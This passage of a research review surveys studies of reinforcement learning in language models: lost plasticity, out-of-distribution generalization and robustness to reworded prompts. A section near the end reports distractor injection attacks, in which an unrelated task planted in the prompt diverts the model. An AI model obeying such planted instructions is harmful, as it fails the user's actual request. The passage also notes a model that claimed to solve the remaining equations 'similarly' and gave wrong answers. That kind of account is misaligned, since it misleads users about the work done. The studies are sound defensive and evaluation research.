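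Rival explanations involve changes inside the network. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that too much supervised fine-tuning leaves a model overconfident and highly sensitive to small changes in its weights, which makes it harder to optimize. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each token. Training signals reach the rest of the network through this layer, and after long training it passed on weaker signals in the directions that new tasks needed. Restoring the layer recovered part of the lost plasticity, and the extent of the damage predicted how much the repair would help. These results are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation with entropy, although the paper's derivation starts from imitation rather than reinforcement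 learning.

A small experiment shows that learning speed can differ even when training doesn't rely on sampled answers. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) gave pairs of copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. That copy later gained more on a new two-move game in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 points. Training on the new game used the model's exact answer probabilities, so unlucky samples couldn't explain the difference. In two of the four versions of the game, the faster learner started behind, so an ordinary accuracy test before training would have ranked the slower learner higher.

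### Alternating weight updates with prompt changes

Tiwari and colleagues tried to protect plasticity by putting some of what a model learns into its prompt. Their method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), treats the weights as "slow" and the prompt as "fast", and repeats a short cycle:

1. GEPA, the prompt optimizer from the Berkeley study, tries prompts on the next few batches of problems. A separate frozen model, GPT-5.2, reads the attempts and suggests edits.
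2. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
3. The model being trained answers each problem eight times, with the answers split equally among the prompts.
4. Reinforcement learning compares all eight answers and updates the weights. After six such steps, the cycle starts again.

A group can now contain a success under one prompt even if the model fails under the others. GEPA also learns from written descriptions of errors, such as where a path went wrong, so it can make progress even when every reward is zero. On the path puzzle, FST began earning rewards after about 50 steps instead of 250.

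Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched on. In CodeIO, the model predicts what a piece of Python code will output. In HoVer-hard, it reads a claim and some initial search results, then writes a query to find the other Wikipedia articles needed to check the claim. The figures are accuracies in percent after training on one task alone:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
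|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| Frozen model with an optimized prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Prompt optimized once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| LANPO, which shows the model reflections on its past attempts | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| FST | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Weight updates improve results on both tasks far more than a better prompt alone does. Optimizing the prompt before reinforcement learning added nothing by the end, even on HoVer-hard, where the researchers gave this step as large a budget as FST used over a whole run. Optimizing it afterwards helped more, raising the trained model's score from 16.4% to 19.3% in a separate HoVer-hard test, but FST reached 21.2%. On both tasks, FST also matched ordinary reinforcement learning's best score in a third of the steps. GEPA's trials added 45–48% more responses per step, but FST still needed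 only about half as many responses in total to reach the same accuracy.

### Maths first, then fact verification

To test plasticity, the researchers trained one copy of a model on maths with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with FST. They then trained both on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning for 400 steps. Neither copy had prompt optimization in this phase, so the comparison tests the weights.

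The copy that had learned maths by ordinary reinforcement learning fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The FST copy came close to the score of a model with no maths training. When the earlier task was physics, the gap was much smaller. The ordinary copy reached 19.9%, and the FST copy reached 24.2% and was still improving. In a separate run, ordinary reinforcement learning from the original Qwen3-8B reached 19.7% on HoVer-hard, so the physics training seems to have caused little loss of plasticity.

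The collapse after maths is therefore a striking result from one pair of tasks. Identical rewards can explain why accuracy stayed at zero, since a model that always fails gets no signal to learn from. But some of the early updates must have made the model worse for accuracy to fall to zero in the first place, because a model with no signal would have stayed as it was.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute FST's advantage to keeping the model closer to its starting point. On three of their four main tasks, FST reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. In maths, however, the two methods moved the model equally far for the same accuracy, and nearly all of FST's improvement came from changes to the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2% with the original prompt. Distance from the starting point therefore doesn't explain the maths result, which most needs explaining. Training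 with several prompts may have kept the model responsive to new instructions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The maths runs also began from a different model. Qwen3-8B was already near its limit on maths, so the researchers fine-tuned the raw pretrained version themselves. The resulting model was worse at following instructions, which could have made it more fragile when the task changed.

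### Three tasks in a row

In a longer test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an easier version of HoVer, then CodeIO, then multiple-choice physics, for 200 steps each. On CodeIO, ordinary reinforcement learning started at 18.5% and peaked at 21.1%. FST came close to its peak in about 80 steps and finished the stage at 39.8%.

They then added three variants of reinforcement learning. One drew 20% of each batch from earlier tasks, another had a KL penalty, and the third had a prompt that GEPA optimized at the start of each task. These are the CodeIO scores at the end of all three stages:

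| Method | CodeIO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| With replay | 19.1 |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2 |
| With a prompt optimized once per task | 34.2 |
| FST | 40.6 |

Forgetting doesn't explain the differences, since every method kept its HoVer accuracy at 44–46%. Replay could do little to help because it protects old tasks and leaves less room in each batch for the new one. The KL result is weaker evidence than it looks because the penalty's strength was 0.001, a fiftieth of the 0.05 that barely restrained the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A penalty strong enough to keep the model close to the reference model might have helped, or it might have blocked learning altogether.

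Optimizing the prompt once per task closed about two-thirds of the gap, but this method used information about when the task changed, which FST did not have. A better prompt can raise accuracy without changing the weights, so FST's lead here doesn't prove that its weights stayed more plastic. FST also learns CodeIO faster from the original model, so part of its lead after 200 steps would exist even if ordinary reinforcement learning had lost no plasticity. FST led by an average of 7.4 points over all three tasks, and CodeIO accounts for 6.7 of them.

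In the single-task experiment, the frozen Qwen3-8B scored 22.8% on CodeIO, and 30.2% with an optimized prompt. If the two experiments used the same test, 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on CodeIO left the updated model slightly below the frozen model, and well below the frozen model with the optimized prompt.

Zero advantages don't obviously explain the stall. At a success rate of 18.5%, about 80% of groups of eight would contain at least one success if all the problems were equally hard. The signal would vanish only if the model solved some problems nearly always and the others almost never. Counting the groups with identical rewards would show whether the signal vanished.

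Changing the order to physics, CodeIO and HoVer gave this result:

| Method | Physics | CodeIO | HoVer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 23.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| FST | 76.6 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 53.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on CodeIO again, but then beat FST on the last task, HoVer. A model that had generally lost the ability to learn would have done badly on HoVer too. The problem seems to come from switching to CodeIO from another task, rather than from a steady loss of plasticity with every update.

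FST also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a sequence of six easier tasks, such as counting letters and rotating matrices. Qwen3-4B learned all six by ordinary training, with 100 steps on each, but FST finished 4.5 points higher on average, mostly because it reached 99.9% on a leg-counting task where ordinary training levelled off at 80%.

### Robot models that kept learning

Hu, Shim and colleagues (*Simple Recipe Works*, 2026) found no such stall in vision-language-action models, which take in a camera image and an instruction and produce robot movements. They used GRPO to train OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one simulated task after another, with no replay or KL penalty. The updates went into a LoRA adapter, as in CLaaS. Each of the three benchmarks had five training tasks and five that the model never trained on. Each result is an average of three runs.

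| Benchmark | Before training | Tasks in sequence | Separate adapter per task | All tasks together | Change on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 85.8 | +5.6 |
| Object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 95.7 | +5.8 |
| Long tasks | 83.0 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 90.5 | +3.3 |

The separate adapters are the control for measuring plasticity. Each one starts from the original model and learns a single task, so earlier tasks can't affect it. Training in sequence did at least as well as training separate adapters on all three benchmarks, so earlier updates caused no measurable loss of plasticity. Forgetting averaged 1 point or less. The updated model also outperformed its frozen version on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

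Training on all tasks together worked slightly better than training on them in sequence, but giving the sequential model twice as many attempts at its weakest task closed the gap in the three settings where the gap was largest. The model also kept its skills through a sequence of 30 tasks.

### What could explain the difference

Model size probably isn't the reason, since 7 and 8 billion parameters are nearly the same. The two studies differ more in other ways:

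| | Tiwari and colleagues, three tasks | Hu and colleagues, spatial benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Written reasoning and an answer | Short sequences of robot movements |
| Tasks | Fact verification, code, physics | Moving a black bowl to a plate from five places |
| Success at the start | 18.5% on CodeIO | 56.9% on average |
| Adapter | None | LoRA |
| Attempts per task | 51,200 | 10,240 |

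The robot tasks were much more alike. Learning to pick up a bowl beside a dish helps a model pick one up from a box, whereas learning to write search queries does little for predicting the output of code. Hu and colleagues also tested a different model on more varied kitchen tasks, such as turning on a tap and closing a drawer. Training on these tasks in sequence raised average success from 18.9% to 29.5%, compared with 31.4% for training on all of them together. Sequential training can therefore work on tasks that aren't near copies, though all of these tasks still involve simple movements of one robot arm.

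Hu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks the model could already do some of the time. At a success rate of 57%, only about 1% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. The study therefore can't show what happens when the model almost always fails a new task, which is when GRPO is most likely to stall.

In the robot study, average success on the spatial benchmark fell from 56.9% to 7.3% when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using an adapter. The published averages imply that this model scored only 41–50% on the first four tasks even right after training on each, so it was both failing to learn new tasks and forgetting old ones. But the researchers kept the adapter's learning rate of 0.00002, which is 20 times the rate in Tiwari and colleagues' runs. A lower rate might have prevented the drop.

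Hu and colleagues argue that an adapter doesn't limit reinforcement learning much, because a pass-or-fail result carries very little information. Their adapter had about 100 million weights with which to learn from the results of some 50,000 attempts. But an adapter can't be essential for plasticity, since Qwen3-4B learned six easy tasks in a row without one.

The robot runs were also shorter. All five tasks together used 51,200 attempts, the same number as one 200-step stage in the language-model study. The 30-task run makes length a less likely explanation, but its results show how well the model kept old skills, not how fast it learned new ones.

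No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Repeating the HoVer, CodeIO and physics sequence with an adapter would test the adapter's effect. Training fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on CodeIO for the same 200 steps would show how much of the stall comes from earlier updates.

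## Harder and unfamiliar problems after training on narrower ones

Even a model that can still learn has to answer new kinds of questions before it has trained on them. If it was trained on short problems and users start sending long ones, its first answers depend on how well that training carries over. Researchers measure this with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that differ in a stated way from the training inputs.

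The best-known claim on the subject is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tests was a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 when the rule is changed for testing. With the cards 1, 3, 6 and king, 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 works under the training rule, but under the new rule the model needs a different equation, such as 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3.

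Chu and colleagues trained models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and found that the reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the changed rules. This result compares the final model with the SFT model it started from, so it doesn't show how either would compare with an earlier checkpoint or the original model.

### The choice of starting checkpoint

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, repeated the card game with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested checkpoints throughout SFT. Accuracy under the old rules kept rising. Accuracy under the new rules peaked early and then fell, and reinforcement learning won back much of the loss. These are the percentages under the new rules:

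| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

They report an 85% recovery for Llama, but these scores imply 75%. Qwen's whole fall and recovery amounts to about six questions, if the test had 234 questions like the one in a follow-up study.

The follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), has the same lead author and uses the same card game and models, so it extends the earlier result but doesn't confirm it independently. It adds a navigation task and a matrix task. In the navigation task, the model trains with compass directions, and the shifted version uses left and right. In the matrix task, the model trains on computing ranks, and the shifted version requires determinants. On all three tasks, an SFT checkpoint did better on the shifted version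 than the model did after reinforcement learning.

SFT does damage here partly because it strengthens the model's habit of writing 10 for every king. It also trains the model to produce only the supplied equation, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any correct one, such as 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 in place of 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1. A developer could easily miss the damage, because the loss on test problems with the old rules kept falling.

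Jin and colleagues then ran GRPO from 16 different SFT checkpoints of the Qwen model. Accuracy under the new rules rose from eight of them and fell from the other eight. Here are seven of the runs, in percent:

| SFT checkpoint | Old rules, before RL | New rules, before RL | New rules, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 300 | 32.05 | 17.52 | 13.25 |
| 500 | 32.05 | 15.38 | 18.38 |
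| 800 | 46.58 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
| 1100 | 57.26 | 13.68 | 16.24 |
| 1300 | 60.70 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1600 | 67.52 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

A researcher would conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model generalize if they tested only checkpoint 800, but that it halves accuracy on the shifted problems if they tested only checkpoint 1300.

The researchers explain these limits by the balance of rewards. In their Llama runs, which used PPO, reinforcement learning helped when the model already solved roughly 40–80% of the old-rule problems. This explanation fits the Qwen runs poorly. Checkpoints 300 and 500 had the same accuracy under the old rules, yet training moved their new-rule scores in opposite directions. At checkpoint 1300, if all the problems were equally hard, only about 16% of groups of four responses would have identical rewards and so give no training signal. A missing signal would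 also leave the score unchanged rather than halve it. A simpler possibility is that reinforcement learning under the old rules also rewards reading a king as 10, so nothing in the reward favours the new rule.

Some of the variation is noise, since each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points with 234 questions and an accuracy around 15–20%. Qwen's decline during SFT isn't steady, and its second-best score under the new rules came at checkpoint 1300.

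The comparison with the best SFT checkpoint also puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, because the researchers identified that checkpoint by its score on the shifted test. The best of the 16 models after reinforcement learning scored 19.67%, the same as the best of the 16 before it. A developer who doesn't know what shift is coming can't pick the best checkpoint in advance, so recovering lost accuracy is useful even if the resulting model never beats that checkpoint.

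### A comparison that includes the original model

The Qwen card-game runs start at checkpoint 100, so they don't show how the model would have done without training, but a broader experiment in the same study does. Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen models on reasoning data from Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek's R1 model. They then trained them on maths problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards. On the shifted tests, which covered science, general knowledge, following instructions, truthfulness and safety, the "best early checkpoint" was the original model.

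| Model and test | Frozen model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, maths | 36.53 | 37.81 | 43.24 |
| Qwen 7B, shifted tests | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Qwen 3B, maths | 26.65 | 25.65 | 27.73 |
| Qwen 3B, shifted tests | 46.36 | 41.98 | 43.57 |

Reinforcement learning again recovered some of the performance lost during SFT, but both models ended slightly below their frozen versions on the shifted tests. The 7B model's scores on some individual tests changed more than its average. The final model scored more than 4 points above the frozen one on two hard knowledge tests and 9 points below it on following instructions.

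Here too, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the starting checkpoint. It raised the 3B model's average score on four shifted tests from 50.5 to 52.7 when training started from SFT checkpoint 600, but lowered it from 48.5 to 46.5 when training started from checkpoint 2400. The frozen model averaged 58.2.

Skipping SFT didn't solve the problem. After 400 steps of GRPO on the original 7B model, maths scores rose slightly, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 33.93% to 15.18%, and the safety score fell from 74.5% to 6.5%. The researchers say the model lacked enough skill at the task for reinforcement learning to work well. But the science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model may have stopped giving answers in a form the scorer could read. These losses are far larger than those Chen and colleagues measured after GRPO.

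### From working out an answer to guessing it

In the card game, the shifted test contradicts a rule the model has learned. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) studies a case where the learned method would still work on the shifted problems, but the model stops using it.

Pang and Wang's model receives the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and has to find inputs that produce it. For example, a function might replace each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. If the output is 22, the model can write the input as ab, work out that a and b must differ by 2, and answer 20, 31 and 42. They call this derivation. The model can also use enumeration, guessing whole strings and checking them one at a time, which is workable with 100 two-digit strings but not with ten billion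 ten-digit ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 updates with GRPO and DAPO's filter, using 18 functions. Each problem had an output of 4–6 digits and asked for two inputs. The familiar test used six new functions of the same type. The shifted tests changed the problems in four ways:

- asking for 3–6 inputs instead of two
- using outputs of 6–10 digits
- making both of these changes at once
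- using functions whose inputs and outputs have different lengths

If a problem asks for k inputs and the model submits m, the score is:

score = (number of different correct inputs, up to k) ÷ (the larger of k and m)

A model that needs three inputs and submits four, two of them correct, scores 0.5. The denominator stops it from raising its score by listing many guesses.

The trained model scored about 91% on the familiar test and stayed above 80% when it had to find more inputs, but it scored 6% on the functions that change the length. Another language model classified the written reasoning and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 samples. The trained model used derivation on 85% of familiar problems but less than half the time on the three harder shifts. Most of its failures were long loops of guesses that hit the response length limit.

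Pang and Wang argue that the model had learned a valid method and used it in training, so neither a weak starting model nor reward hacking explains this result. They also found that, before the model wrote any reasoning, its internal state gave some indication of which method it would use. The model may therefore have chosen a method before analysing the function.

The fall from 91% to 6% is a robustness drop, but it doesn't show that training made the model worse. The researchers don't report the untrained model's score on the shifted problems, which may just be much harder. The change of method is better evidence of a problem with what the model learned, because the model could still have used derivation.

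### Adding problems with only one answer

The remedy was to mix in functions for which every output comes from exactly one input, such as reversing the digits and adding 1 to each. These made up half of the training problems. They ask for a single answer, so they resemble the shifted tests less than the original training problems do. Over three runs on the length-changing functions, the results were:

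| Training problems | Accuracy | Share of responses using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible inputs only | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half with a single possible input | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Accuracy on the familiar problems hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have seen no reason to prefer the better model.

Pang and Wang explain the improvement by how much information each step of reasoning provides. Finding the only correct string among a million takes about 19.9 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). Deriving one digit provides about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so six steps are enough. Rejecting one wrong guess provides about 0.0000014 bits. When only one input is correct, guessing almost never earns a reward, so training favours derivation more strongly.

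They connect this to the reward with a short proof. Let p be the model's chance of eventually succeeding from its current point in the response. With a reward only for the final answer, the average training signal for each token equals that token's effect on p:

credit for a token = p after the token − p before it

GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, but with large groups its average update has the same direction as if each token had its own advantage. Steps that narrow the search therefore become more likely, even though no one scores them individually. But this equivalence applies to any task with a pass-or-fail reward at the end, so it doesn't by itself predict which method a model will use on unfamiliar problems.

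Adding 18 more functions with several possible inputs didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from greater variety. A second set of functions gave the same overall result. Lowering the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, or banning certain digits from the answer, also made derivation more common.

When three-quarters of the training problems had a single possible input, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than the model trained on an even split. In a sample of problems where the models disagreed, it made execution errors in 32.8% of its responses, compared with 24.2% for the even-split model. In one case, it set up the right equations, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and gave two wrong answers.

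More frequent use of derivation probably explains only part of the mixed training's effect. Even if all of the narrowly trained model's correct answers came from derivation, at most 11% of its derivations succeeded. At that rate, using derivation 93% of the time would give an accuracy of about 10%, not 21.7%. The mixed training may also have made derivations more reliable, unless the additional problems on which the model used derivation happened to be easier.

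Pang and Wang do report the untrained model's scores on ordinary maths tests, where it averaged 35.1%, compared with 35.9% after narrow training and 39.8% after mixed training. Training on digit puzzles therefore didn't harm overall maths performance, but the evidence that it helped is weak, because nearly nine-tenths of the mixed model's gain comes from three competition tests with only 30 or 40 questions each.

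The study depends on one chosen model. The researchers excluded two others because one was too weak and the other too strong to show how training shapes the choice of method. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27.1% on the familiar problems after training, while Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% after 20 steps. The results therefore show that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

### Questions about what people believe

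*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to track what people in a story know and believe. For example, if Anna puts a ball in a box and leaves, and Ben moves it to a drawer while she is away, the model should answer that Anna will look for it in the box.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with REINFORCE++ on each of three datasets and every combination of them, producing seven models. HiToM uses stories generated from templates, FANToM uses natural conversations, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult. Each dataset contributed 900 training examples. The table compares the untrained model, prompted to reason step by step, with the three models trained on a single dataset. Bold marks each trained model's score on the dataset it was trained on.

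| Test | Untrained | HiToM training | FANToM training | ExploreToM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 44.4 | **82.9** | 41.7 | 37.1 |
| FANToM | 27.0 | 18.5 | **91.5** | 14.5 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 56.9 | 54.4 | **85.1** |
| OpenToM (never trained on) | 59.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

The seven models' OpenToM scores ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%. With about 600 questions, each score has a standard error of around 2 points, so training produced no clear gain or loss.

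Narrow training can harm performance on a related task: the model's score on FANToM fell from 27% to 14.5% after training on ExploreToM. The untrained model scored 20.5% without step-by-step prompting, so part of the fall could be because the trained model no longer benefited from that prompt. The questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The model was therefore systematically wrong both before and after this training, perhaps because it answered as if every character knew everything in the conversation. The rise to 91.5% after training on FANToM may also be less impressive than it looks, because a model that starts at 27% could reach 73% just by reversing its answers.

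Training on FANToM also didn't improve results on another question format. When the models had to list which characters in the same kind of conversation knew a fact, the model trained only on FANToM scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

The model did much better on one shifted test, but Sarangi and Salam doubt that this shows real understanding. The test used HiToM, whose questions increase in "order". A fourth-order question is about where A thinks B thinks C thinks D believes an object is. After training on orders one to three, the model's accuracy on the unseen fourth-order questions rose from 34.2% to 94.2%, but it scored only 73.3% on first-order questions, which should be the easiest.

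Sarangi and Salam think the model learned patterns in the story templates that are more useful for higher-order questions. This is supported by the fact that a model trained only on fourth-order questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0% on first-order ones. A model that was tracking four nested beliefs should be able to track one. But the researchers didn't identify the pattern or remove it from the stories, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

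### Practice in a simulated laboratory

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) reports a more favourable result from ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does tasks such as boiling a substance or building a circuit. Familiar tasks use the same goal templates as training but with different objects and layouts, while shifted tasks use new goal templates. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress.

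Their system has a planner that sets sub-goals and an executor that chooses each action. They trained the planner with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The executor first learned by reinforcement learning from recorded episodes, then practised in the simulation, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the earlier version. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this online practice helped more on shifted tasks than on familiar ones. On familiar tasks, it improved scores on easy and medium ones but made little difference on hard ones.

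Park and Kwon suggest that practice corrects errors in carrying out a plan, which are more common in unfamiliar tasks. Shifted tasks also leave more room for improvement. The main text doesn't specify which tasks the executor practised on. If those tasks included the new goal templates, the result shows that a model can learn from unfamiliar tasks when it trains on them, not that its earlier training generalizes to them.

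The baseline for that comparison is the executor before online practice, which had already had a good deal of training. Their main results also include a frozen model with a prompt that alternates reasoning and actions, and a single agent trained with GRPO. The scores, as percentages, are:

| Base model | Frozen: familiar | Frozen: shifted | GRPO: familiar | GRPO: shifted | Multi²: familiar | Multi²: shifted |
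|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 20.8 | 9.3 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 60.7 | 29.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.3 | 8.9 | 38.5 | 13.7 | 70.0 | 31.3 |
| Llama 8B | 23.2 | 10.3 | 25.8 | 4.6 | 67.6 | 30.7 |

Compared with the frozen model, the full system gained about twice as much on familiar tasks as on shifted ones, even though its final stage of training helped most on the shifted tasks. Its score on the shifted tasks was still about three times the frozen model's.

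The agents trained with GRPO alone had mixed results. With Llama, they scored 2.6 points higher than the frozen model on familiar tasks but 5.7 points lower on shifted ones. The frozen models had worked examples in their prompts and the trained ones didn't, which may explain part of that loss.

### Why the results differ

The studies ask related but different questions:

| Test | What changed | Practice on the changed problems | Main baseline |
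|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | A rule from training no longer holds | No | SFT checkpoints |
| Digit puzzles | More answers, longer strings or new types of function | No | The same model on familiar problems |
| Beliefs in stories | New datasets and question formats | No | The untrained model |
| ScienceWorld | New goal templates | Not specified in the main text | The executor before online practice |

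A changed rule is the hardest case for a model without feedback, because the better it has learned the old rule, the stronger the habit it has to overcome. The old method still worked on the digit puzzles, so changing the mix of training problems could help even without examples of the shift. Combining datasets didn't help in the belief tests, where the model trained on all three scored 59.4% on OpenToM, almost exactly the same as the untrained model.

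How bad the failures look also depends on the baselines. The digit puzzles have the largest drop but no reported score for the untrained model on the shifted problems. OpenToM does have a score for the untrained model, and training changed it by less than 3 points in either direction. Narrow training often adds little on unfamiliar problems, and the FANToM result shows it can leave a model worse than its frozen version.

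A model that keeps receiving updates may also train on the new problems soon after failing them. The narrowly trained digit-puzzle model might still succeed often enough to learn from them. If each response independently had a 6% chance of being fully correct, a group of 16 would contain at least one correct response about 63% of the time. Pang and Wang didn't continue its training on the shifted problems, so it isn't known whether those successes would restore derivation or reinforce lucky guesses.

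## Reworded, misleading and unanswerable prompts

A user can ask a familiar question in new words, paste in irrelevant text, or include a false claim about the answer. The right answer stays the same, but a model trained by reinforcement learning may have learned behavior that depends on the wording of its training prompts. Other prompts have no answer or should be refused, but training on solvable problems never rewards a model for declining.

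### Reworded instructions

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained two Qwen models that answer questions about images, such as exam diagrams, medical scans and documents. They tested each model with its usual prompt, with a reworded instruction, and with heavier changes made by software. A reworded instruction might, for example, ask for the answer after a different marker. These are average accuracies over the seven tests, calculated from the published scores:

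| Model and training | Usual prompt | Reworded instruction | Heavier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, frozen | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 |
| with GRPO | 52.2 | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| with GRPO on five templates | 51.5 | 50.4 | 38.0 |
| with PIRL | 52.8 | 52.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, frozen | 55.4 | 55.8 | 43.8 |
| with GRPO | 57.5 | 56.3 | 42.8 |
| with GRPO on five templates | 57.0 | 56.1 | 43.6 |
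| with PIRL | 58.4 | 57.8 | 45.7 |

Ordinary GRPO training raised scores about 2 points above the frozen model's on the usual prompt, but rewording the instruction removed most or all of that gain. On reworded prompts, the average difference between the trained and frozen models was less than 1.5 points, which the researchers treat as inconclusive.

On some individual tests, GRPO made models less accurate than their frozen versions under the heavier changes. On questions about radiology images, GRPO raised the older model's accuracy from 64.7% to 73.5% with the usual prompt. Under the heavier changes, the GRPO-trained model scored 61.4%, while the frozen model scored 66.1%. The newer model showed the same reversal, scoring 64.9% after GRPO and 69.0% when frozen. A developer who tested only the usual prompt would have seen a gain of about 9 points for both models.

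However, the heavier changes also turned multiple-choice maths questions into open ones and altered the layout of documents. The switch to open questions lowered the score of every model, including the frozen ones, by at least 47 points on the maths test. The reworded instructions are therefore a cleaner test of whether a model depends on its training prompt.

### Training on varied prompts

Tang and colleagues blame part of the problem on how the reward treats formatting. A standard checker gives 1 only to a correct answer in the required format, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. If a model uses the right format with probability f and gets the content right with probability c, independently, then:

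share of reward variance due to content = (1 − c) ÷ (1 − f · c)

When f and c are both 0.5, the share is 67%, and the rest of the variation in reward comes from formatting. Raising f to 0.95 increases the share to 95%. The problem should therefore matter most early in training, or when drift introduces an unfamiliar answer format.

The training method PIRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a missing or misplaced answer. It adds a very small bonus based on whether another model judges that the response implies the correct answer. During training, PIRL also makes small changes to the numbers that represent the instruction inside the model, choosing changes that lower the reward. It penalizes the model for responding differently to the changed instruction.

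PIRL beat the frozen models by 2.8 and 2.1 points on reworded instructions, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause the loss seen under ordinary GRPO. On the older model's three exam tests, rewording lowered GRPO's average by 2.3 points. The loss was 0.6 points with five training templates alone, and zero with the templates and the new reward. With all parts of the method together, accuracy rose by 0.6 points. These last three results are too close to show which part helped. A developer could reasonably start with the templates, which are much simpler to add.

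### Irrelevant tasks in the prompt

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested a stronger disturbance, in which someone plants an unrelated task in the prompt and tells the model to do that instead. They compared a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model before and after its RLVR stage, the last stage of its post-training. The figures are accuracies in percent on maths problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions:

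| Planted task | Maths, before RLVR | Maths, after RLVR | Knowledge, before RLVR | Knowledge, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Arithmetic | 12.4 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| Code | 31.4 | 29.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Symbols | 19.5 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 4.7 |
| Competition maths | 17.4 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Logic | 13.8 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

After RLVR, the model did slightly better on clean prompts but worse with every kind of planted task. Its accuracy on knowledge questions was 7 points lower on average.

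The paper's own column headings are reversed, which would mean that RLVR lowered clean accuracy and made the model more robust. The caption and discussion both describe the opposite result, so the headings are probably swapped, and the table above follows the text. Confirming this would require rerunning the two checkpoints, which are public.

Even with that correction, RLVR didn't create the weakness, because the earlier checkpoint already lost most of its accuracy on knowledge questions when a task was planted. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so both versions were mostly doing something other than trying to answer the question. The maths results are weaker evidence. With 500 problems, most of the five differences between the two versions could be noise, though all go in the same direction. The comparison also covers only one pair of checkpoints and one stage of training.

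Training can reduce this weakness. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 5,100 examples of answering the original question and ignoring the planted task. Its accuracy on knowledge questions with planted tasks in the prompt rose from about 4% to 56%. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised it to 58%, but training on the pairs alone had almost no effect. The training examples used the same categories of planted task as the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist new categories. Zhang and colleagues also didn't try reinforcement learning on responses the model generated during training.

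### Misleading captions and false starts

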